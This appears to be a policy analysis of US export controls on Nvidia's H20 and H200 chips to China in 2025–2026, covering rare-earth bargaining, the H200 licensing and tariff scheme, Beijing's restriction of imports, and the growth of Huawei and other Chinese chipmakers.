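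The biggest change was in the trade talks with China. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets that go into cars, weapons and electronics. On 4 April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Car factories soon ran short of magnets, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week in May. At talks in London in June, China agreed to approve exports faster and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions, including one on chip-design software.

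Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip used in the talks. Both men took part in the negotiations, and the timing supports their account. But Bessent had told senators in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths, and by July both men had an interest in presenting a concession as a shrewd trade. China's commerce ministry described the approval as Washington's own initiative, and within weeks Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip. Beijing may have wanted something better, such as access to high-bandwidth memory, which the Financial Times reported it was seeking that August. The H20 looks more like something Washington offered because it was a small concession than something Beijing demanded.

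Administration officials also argued that China should depend on American technology. If Chinese developers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would earn less and improve more slowly. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, held this view, which also motivated the decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. But he was already in the White House when officials stopped H20 sales in April, so the argument explains some officials' support for the reversal better than its timing. It is also hard to reconcile with the 15 percent charge, since a government trying to spread a product would not normally make it less profitable to sell. Lutnick then undermined the policy by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, the remark offended Chinese leaders and helped turn them against the H20.

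Revenue can't explain the July promise, because the demand for a share became public only in August. It may help to explain why the licences took more than three weeks to arrive. Even if Nvidia had sold $5 billion a quarter, the most it hoped for, 15 percent would have raised $3 billion a year, a tiny sum for a government that takes in over $5 trillion. Officials seem to have valued the precedent more. Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China (Fortune, 2025). Revenue mattered more in the next round. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Trump opened by asking for 50 percent of H200 sales.

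On this evidence, the trade talks best explain why the ban ended in July, and Nvidia's lobbying is the most likely reason the United States offered the H20 in particular. Neither the exporters' profit nor the government's revenue was enough by itself in the inequality given earlier, which also needs a term for retaliation. China could harm the United States for as long as the ban lasted, much as Barrett and Dannenberg warned that countries outside a climate agreement could retaliate against its tariffs. Few other states have anything like China's control over rare earths, so most outsiders could not put this pressure on a chip coalition, but a treaty without China would face it from the first day.

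### The autumn truce and the affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that the list did not name. The affiliates rule of that month closed this gap by automatically applying the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. It threatened the equipment makers more than it threatened Nvidia, because the controls on AI chips already covered any buyer with a Chinese parent company.

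Beijing answered on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. It copied the American method by claiming the right to license goods made abroad if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measures for a year. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November, less than six weeks after publishing it. This exchange is much clearer evidence than the H20 reversal that rare earths gave China leverage, because both governments announced matching suspensions for the same period.

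The year ended without a settlement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. It took effect without public consultation, which the law allows for export controls, and BIS put off considering the comments it had received on the original rule. On the same day, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry also extended its suspension of measures against 11 companies on a separate blacklist for two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) linked that extension to trade talks held in New York and Washington in September.

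The affiliates rule is now used as leverage in negotiations and comes up for renewal along with China's measures. That makes it a poor basis for planning, because a Chinese subsidiary has good reason to stock up on equipment while the suspension lasts. It also ties a security rule to disputes that have nothing to do with chips. A chip coalition would have to keep its ban out of such deals, which would be difficult when the same officials negotiate both.

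### Trust in American controls

Twenty national security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick in late July 2025 asking him to reverse the H20 decision. They called it a strategic misstep and argued the chip would strengthen Chinese AI. The revenue share drew sharper criticism. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy at the National Security Council, asked whether Washington would next sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15 percent commission. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, pointed to the constitutional ban on export taxes. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that "export controls aren't bargaining chips", and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, also objected to the precedent.

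Most of the public criticism came from Americans. Allied governments said more about the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted their own purchases, than about the H20, which did not affect them directly. Their relative silence is weak evidence that the episode did no harm. Washington had spent years asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China on security grounds, and it had now relaxed its own controls in return for trade concessions and money. A Dutch minister facing complaints from ASML could reasonably ask why Dutch companies should bear a cost that Nvidia had escaped. But neither country dropped its controls in response, so the penalty for breaking a promise, P in the inequality, seems to have been small in practice.

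The administration replied that it had given away very little. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Lutnick said it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is about a fifth faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. Officials evidently understood this in April, because they defined the ban by memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. They imposed it for fear that H20s would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and if that danger was real in April, it still existed in July.

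A government can reasonably bargain away its restrictions on a weak chip while keeping those on stronger ones, and this would have been a convincing defense of the 15 percent deal if Washington had kept its restrictions on stronger chips. But in December 2025, less than four months after the deal, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

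## The H200 licences, from approval to halt

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' alerts, reports that the offer also covered AMD's MI325X. Trump had met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, and Jensen Huang in Washington five days before the announcement. Over the following year Washington licensed the sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia stopped shipping them.

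### A larger concession than the H20

In July 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, which it had been selling there legally three months earlier. The US had never allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, one of the two accelerators that the October 2022 controls blocked, but with larger and faster memory. Trump was allowing the sale of an improved version of a chip that the controls were meant to keep from China.

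The H200 scores 15,832 on BIS's measure of total processing performance (about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers). Since October 2023, any data centre chip scoring 4,800 or more had needed a licence to be exported to China. The table compares Nvidia's published specifications with the ceiling BIS set in January 2026.

| | H20 | H200 | Ceiling in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
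| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | Under 21,000 |
| Memory speed | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Under 6,500 GB/s |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 141 GB | None |

The H20 and H200 are closest in memory speed, the H20's main strength. Training new models depends more on processing performance, where the H200's is 6.7 times that of the H20. To match 10,000 H200s, a Chinese company would need about 67,000 H20s, plus the power to run them and the equipment to connect them.

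Supporters could answer that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its press release on the new rule that controls should change with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had been making much the same argument for years. But the H200 was also the best chip that a Chinese company could legally import, and each new Nvidia generation would make the one before it look harmless by comparison.

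### The January rule and its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the announcement into effect 38 days later, on 15 January 2026, without public consultation. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that were below the ceiling and already on sale in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceeded the ceiling and stayed under a presumption of denial.

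To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify a long list of facts, including that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS added these conditions a month after congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers a similar priority, but it let exporters certify their own compliance and kept the job of judging those certifications. Because Nvidia couldn't fill all its orders in 2026, a strict official could have refused almost any application on these grounds.

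BIS also limited how much of each model an exporter can ship to China. Measured by total processing performance, shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same model since its launch. An exporter that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could send 500,000 to China. Because the count is cumulative, the cap doesn't shrink when American sales fall. Read literally, though, the rule would bar any chip designed only for China, as the H800 and H20 were, because it would have no American sales.

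The conditions also bar military and intelligence users from buying the chips. Buyers must screen their customers, describe their physical security and list remote users from China and seven other countries. Cloud companies need BIS's approval to share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, with anyone not named in the application. Most of this activity would take place inside Chinese data centres, where BIS has little means of checking compliance beyond what buyers choose to report.

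Under the rule, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so on paper Alibaba could get H200s more easily in Hangzhou than in Malaysia.

### Collecting 25 percent through a tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the direct route to China doesn't pass through the United States. Two provisions in the rule pushed Nvidia to ship the chips through the United States anyway. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment on US soil before export. The rule also covers only chips exported from the United States. Exports from other countries remained under a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

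A 25 percent import duty on chips that meet the same performance thresholds took effect on the same day as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Trump imposed the duty under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government. That leaves the duty on chips not meant for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. An importer therefore pays 25 percent on an H200 that is going on to China.

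US customs law normally refunds nearly all the duty on imports that later leave the country, which is known as drawback. Trump's proclamation ruled out drawback for this tariff. Otherwise, Nvidia could have paid the duty at the port and reclaimed most of it a few weeks later, when the chips left for China. Importers can also avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's tariff territory. But BIS requires the laboratory to do its testing inside that territory, which seems to rule out this option too.

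The import duty was a much safer way, legally, to collect money than the 15 percent share of 2025. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and the president can cite section 232 for the duty, whereas no statute supported the 15 percent share. The duty also makes it easier to avoid the ban on licence fees, because customs officials collect it when the chips arrive, whether or not BIS later grants a licence.

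The tariff could be challenged. A court that followed the IBM ruling and considered the tariff's effect rather than its form might treat a duty on goods only passing through the United States as an export tax. The tariff also fits poorly with the proclamation's stated concern about US dependence on foreign chips, because chips on their way to China don't increase that dependence. Nvidia now has payments to recover, which it did not in 2025. But it would be suing the government that licenses its sales, and as with the revenue share, no one else is well placed to sue.

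The government received at most $0.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That was many times what the 15 percent arrangement could have raised, but a tiny amount relative to the federal budget.

### What was licensed and what arrived

Beijing's reluctance was clear before the rule took effect. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported the rule on 13 January and included an earlier Bloomberg headline in which David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed such sales, said China was "rejecting" the H200.

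By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia shipped no Hopper accelerators to China in the quarter to late April. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington was licensing a wider group of buyers at the time, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

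The first sizeable deliveries came in August, eight months after Trump's announcement. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, and a few other companies might soon receive similar numbers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Beijing was now granting import licences case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

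In practice, the H200s went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing runs it as a separate customs territory. A chip sent there could therefore count as delivered to China under American rules before it counted as imported under Beijing's.

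Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US allowance for the ten approved companies | Up to about 1 million |
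| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Imports Beijing was reportedly willing to approve, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by several internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The 600,000 figure is the least reliable one here, because it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The deliveries fit those sales better. AsiaOne reported that an eight-chip H200 server was offered on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was roughly $37,000 a chip, including a share of the rest of the server. If licensed buyers paid between $25,000 and $37,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales since spring, at most $3.3 billion, would come to at most 90,000 to 130,000 chips. Ten companies with 10,000 each would account for most of that.

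Even at this small scale, five companies with 10,000 H200s each would together have about as much processing performance as all the H20s that Nvidia sold to China in its last quarter before the April 2025 ban.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

Chinese technology companies wanted the H200, as the tripling of the server price shows, but their government refused it. Neither of the two ministries that Reuters approached commented, so the evidence for the government's reasons comes from officials' reported instructions and from outside observers.

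Reuters' sources gave dependence on the United States as the reason. Washington had stopped H20 exports without warning in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and it could withdraw an H200 licence just as quickly. A Chinese company that built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software would be exposed to each such change. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of defence.

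Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would also rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Domestic suppliers need large customers to pay for their next designs, and ByteDance can't provide that money if it is buying 100,000 H200s.

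However, Beijing didn't impose a complete ban, which would have slowed Chinese AI developers. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, or running finished models, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first. This directs the limited supply of H200s to the task for which Chinese chips are weakest. Unlike a ban, it also lets Beijing loosen or tighten the limits as domestic chips improve.

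The policy is expensive for the companies. In October, an H200 cost about $74,000 more on the unofficial market than a year earlier, while hundreds of thousands of the same chip reportedly sat across the border. Chinese buyers also turned to a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Those orders may not all become sales, as Nvidia learned from the H20, but even a fifth of them, at list price, would bring in more than twice as much as the H200 has so far in China.

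### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the H200 policy moved in step with their diplomacy for most of that time. Reuters reported the ten approved buyers in May, the month of their Beijing summit. The first large deliveries came in August, a few weeks before Xi visited Washington in September. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the two summits produced a bilateral Board of Trade, a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, a promise to communicate better about the risks of AI, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

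None of those agreements settled how many H200s China would accept. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might start there to build trust. Beijing may have let in a few shipments before the September visit as a courtesy, or the timing may be a coincidence and the companies received their import licences when officials finished processing them.

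By the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, chips had become a subject to avoid. Huang had resigned a week earlier over an affair with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing denied. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that US officials said beforehand that Trump wouldn't raise Nvidia with Xi and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. In the hour-long meeting, Trump asked for more purchases from American farmers. He expected to see Xi again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

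### The halt

Nvidia had stopped its shipments by then. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't say why or for how long. The previous day BIS had published its rule on remote access and Southeast Asia, and on the same day Nvidia created a board committee to oversee export controls, national security policy and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the company's first board chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

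Technopolis News concluded that Nvidia had chosen to walk away and accept a multibillion-dollar loss rather than test Washington's patience any further. That is plausible for a company whose chief executive had just resigned in a scandal, but Kress's words support two other explanations at least as well.

Beijing may have stopped issuing import permits, which would have left Nvidia with nobody to ship to and no sales to lose by announcing a halt. But sales had been rising, from none in the spring to under $0.9 billion in the summer and $2.4 billion in the autumn. If Beijing really was prepared to admit up to 200,000 chips, between a third and a half of that quota may have been unused. Alternatively, US officials may have privately told Nvidia to stop, as they had told it directly about the H20 in April 2025 without publishing a rule. Nothing public confirms this, and a company normally has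 to tell its investors about an order that affects its sales.

Washington hasn't withdrawn the policy. Even the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the H200 under case-by-case licensing, so Nvidia could resume shipments if BIS and Beijing both agreed.

### Exporters, politicians or the buyer

Chip company profits probably did not decide policy, though the H200's approval is the best evidence that commercial pressure wins in the end. Huang lobbied for months and won approval to sell a chip far better than the one he had lost. By his own account, he also bargained Trump down from 50 percent to 25. But Nvidia had wanted to sell Blackwell chips too, and the ceiling excluded them. The November rule is harder still to explain by commercial pressure. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, Technopolis News reported,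 while the H200 was worth $9.6 billion a year at its autumn rate. Officials guided by chip company profits would hardly have conceded the smaller sum and then put several times as much at risk.

Politics explains the timing better. Trump was open to the argument that China should depend on American chips, he controlled the licences, and he had just made a truce with Xi. In November 2026 the mood changed within a week, and few politicians wanted to be seen helping Nvidia, even though it had record revenue and the same products and arguments as before. The scandal can't have been the whole cause. Only four days passed between Huang's resignation and the rule's publication, and officials rarely draft such a complex rule that quickly. They had probably prepared it earlier and found it easier to issue once he had gone. The Republicans had also just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

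If the political reading is right, the government hardened its position because of a scandal and could soften it when the scandal fades, so a ban may not last. Nvidia's boom also made it easy to be strict in November.

The Chinese government's decisions had the most effect on how many H200s crossed the border. The US government permitted up to about a million, and China let in perhaps a tenth of them. From January to July, American policy was permissive, but almost no chips crossed. Weak demand was not the reason, since the companies that would have used the chips were paying triple prices to get them.

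Washington decided whether Nvidia could sell H200s to China, while Beijing controlled how many were sold. Lobbying seems to have mattered mainly for Washington's decision, and only while the president was willing to listen. A state outside an AI agreement would seldom be in China's position, because it would usually have no chip industry to protect and so no reason to leave 600,000 accelerators in a warehouse. If a coalition's leading member relaxed its ban for such a state, as Washington did for China, the state would probably buy every chip on offer, and a halt eleven months later wouldn't recover any of them.

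## How far Chinese chips have replaced imports

Beijing could leave H200s waiting in Hong Kong partly because Chinese companies had other chips to use. Chinese suppliers shipped 41 percent of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2025 and about half in the first half of 2026. Their chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, so their share of the computing power may be much smaller.

### Chips shipped

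The most detailed counts come from the market research company IDC. In 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million accelerator cards in China, AMD about 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, according to IDC figures that Reuters obtained and that appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei shipped roughly half of the Chinese companies' cards.

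Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The two companies' shares imply a market of about 2 million chips in six months, the same pace as in 2025. Since the number of chips sold wasn't growing, Chinese suppliers grew by replacing Nvidia's chips.

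Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19 percent. AMD and the smaller Chinese companies had the remaining 19 percent, so the Chinese share was between 47 and 66 percent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

The investment bank Bernstein and the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce also publish estimates. Bernstein's *中国AI* put the Chinese share at 17 percent in 2023. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) gives the bank's later figures but doesn't specify whether they measure the number of chips or their value.

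| Period | Source | Nvidia | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bernstein | – | 17% |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 66% | – |
| 2025 | Bernstein | about 40% | – |
| 2025 | IDC, cards shipped | 55% | 41% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, cards shipped | 34% | 47–66% |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | about 8% | about 80% |
| 2026, forecast | TrendForce | – | 50% |

Bernstein's forecast of 8 percent for Nvidia's share of China's data center AI chip market and IDC's figure of 34 percent may count different things. 凤凰网科技's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that IDC didn't say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it counted banned chips such as the B200 and B300. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China between late January and late July came to less than $0.9 billion, or about 36,000 chips at $25,000 each. Roughly 95 percent of the Nvidia chips in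 IDC's count must therefore be something else, which could be weaker cards that US rules allow, smuggled chips or both.

Some chips sold under Chinese brands also contain imported parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Huawei was relying partly on stock it had built up or smuggled before and after the controls tightened. IDC's 41 percent figure for 2025 therefore measures how many buyers had switched to Chinese brands, and overstates how much of the manufacturing China had replaced.

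### Money

The table shows IDC's 2025 card counts alongside the companies' latest revenue, converted at 6.67 yuan to the dollar. Huawei's revenue figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and those for Cambricon, Hygon and MetaX come from 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

| Company | Cards shipped, 2025 | Latest revenue |
|---|---|---|
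| Huawei | 812,000 | About $12bn expected from AI chips in 2026 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | – |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | $1.4bn, January to September 2026, up 107% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | – |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | $2.2bn, January to September 2026, up 58%, including general-purpose processors |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | $0.4–0.5bn, January to September 2026, up 106–151% |

If Huawei ships the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, $12 billion works out at about $8,000 a chip. An H20 cost $12,000 to $15,000 and an H200 considerably more. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers for all its products was also about $12 billion in just the first half of its fiscal 2027, so the company has lost less of its Chinese income than its share of the accelerator market there suggests.

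Cambricon's revenue for nine months was smaller than the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter. But the company is targeting at least 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) of revenue over 2026 to 2028, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Its inventories rose by 41 percent in three months to 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. 中国证券报 interpreted the increase as a move to lock in supplies. However, customers' advance payments fell over the same quarter, so some of the stock may not have buyers yet.

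### Computing power

Epoch AI compares chips by total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, and converts the result to H100-equivalents. The average Huawei chip of 2026 equals about 0.6 H100s and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9.

IDC's unit shares can therefore correspond to very different shares of computing power. Huawei's 572,000 chips from the first half of 2026 equal about 336,000 H100s in computing power, if their average power per chip matches Huawei's average for the year. The table shows Huawei's share of Huawei and Nvidia's combined computing power in China under three extreme assumptions about what Nvidia shipped.

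| If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Huawei's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 101,000 | 77% |
| H200 | 678,000 | 33% |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.3 million | 13% |

Huawei accounted for 46 percent of the chips that it and Nvidia shipped in China. Its share of the computing power would be far higher if Nvidia's chips were weak, legal ones and far lower if many were smuggled Blackwells. IDC doesn't identify the Nvidia chips, so its figures don't show whether Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia in China.

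Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million worldwide. In computing power, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6 percent. Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million figure by adding up the chips that each of Huawei's memory sources could support. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number, based on Huawei's own plans.

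Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the site holds Ascend chips worth 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has grown quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

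### What limits Huawei's output

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no EUV machines, so it makes Huawei's newer processors with repeated DUV exposures. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin. It expects SMIC's chips to stay about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

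A designer can make up for less densely packed transistors with a larger piece of silicon, or die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D is 0.2, 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the 910C, have no defects, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies. Each wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it yields nearly three times as many good ones. The real defect rate isn't public, but the higher yield is probably why Huawei shrank its dies to about 400 square millimetres for the new Ascend 950. The 950 has about half the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

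High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, available in China | 750,000 |
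| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only about one in six of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half use no high-bandwidth memory. Huawei aims the chips without it at the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt, because that stage depends less on fast memory. The remaining third or so use foreign memory, but they account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power that year because the 910C is more powerful than the 950.

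The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to assign 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. CXMT also has money to invest. Its revenue reached $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, partly because of a worldwide memory shortage (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Under an optimistic assumption about China's memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

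Energy is less of a constraint because China has plenty of electricity, but weaker chips use more of it for the same work. Horinger now has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while Epoch AI's projections for the next building, which will use Ascend 950s, imply only about 270. To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 of them in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Connections between distant chips in such a large system are slower and more crowded, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system works.

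### Software written for Nvidia

Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek also used Western chips to run most of its finished models.

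Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026 in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Other companies can reuse the published code, which saves them some of the work of switching. Training is harder to move than inference because a single run needs thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If such runs become routine, Nvidia will lose its strongest remaining advantage with Chinese customers.

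### Whether the controls created the competitors

Jensen Huang says that Washington forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, similarly told investors in October 2026 that Chinese customers do not have a very strong motive to develop substitutes while they can still get ASML's equipment, yam News reported. Bernstein, which sells research to investors rather than chips, agrees that the controls gave Chinese designers a unique opportunity, since they no longer had to compete with the world's best products.

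Opponents answer that Beijing would have built up its own suppliers anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that favours strict controls, argues that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington sells, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. In its view, American sales barely affect Huawei's growth, which depends on how many chips it can make.

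Trends before 2022 support both sides of the debate over whether export controls sped up China's replacement of imported chips. China was expanding its production of older kinds of chips long before the controls, which largely didn't cover them. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. In AI accelerators, however, Chinese policy had won over few customers while they could still buy Nvidia's best chips. Chinese suppliers had only 17 percent of the market in 2023, a year after the first controls, and 41 percent or more two years later.

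China's response when Washington eased its restrictions weakens Nvidia's case against them. In 2025 TrendForce raised its estimate of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases from 42 to 49 percent because the H20 was returning to the market. But Beijing steered buyers away from the H20 and later limited imports of the H200. If US restrictions were the only reason buyers switched to Chinese chips, renewed access should have slowed the switch, but Beijing's intervention prevented that in both cases.

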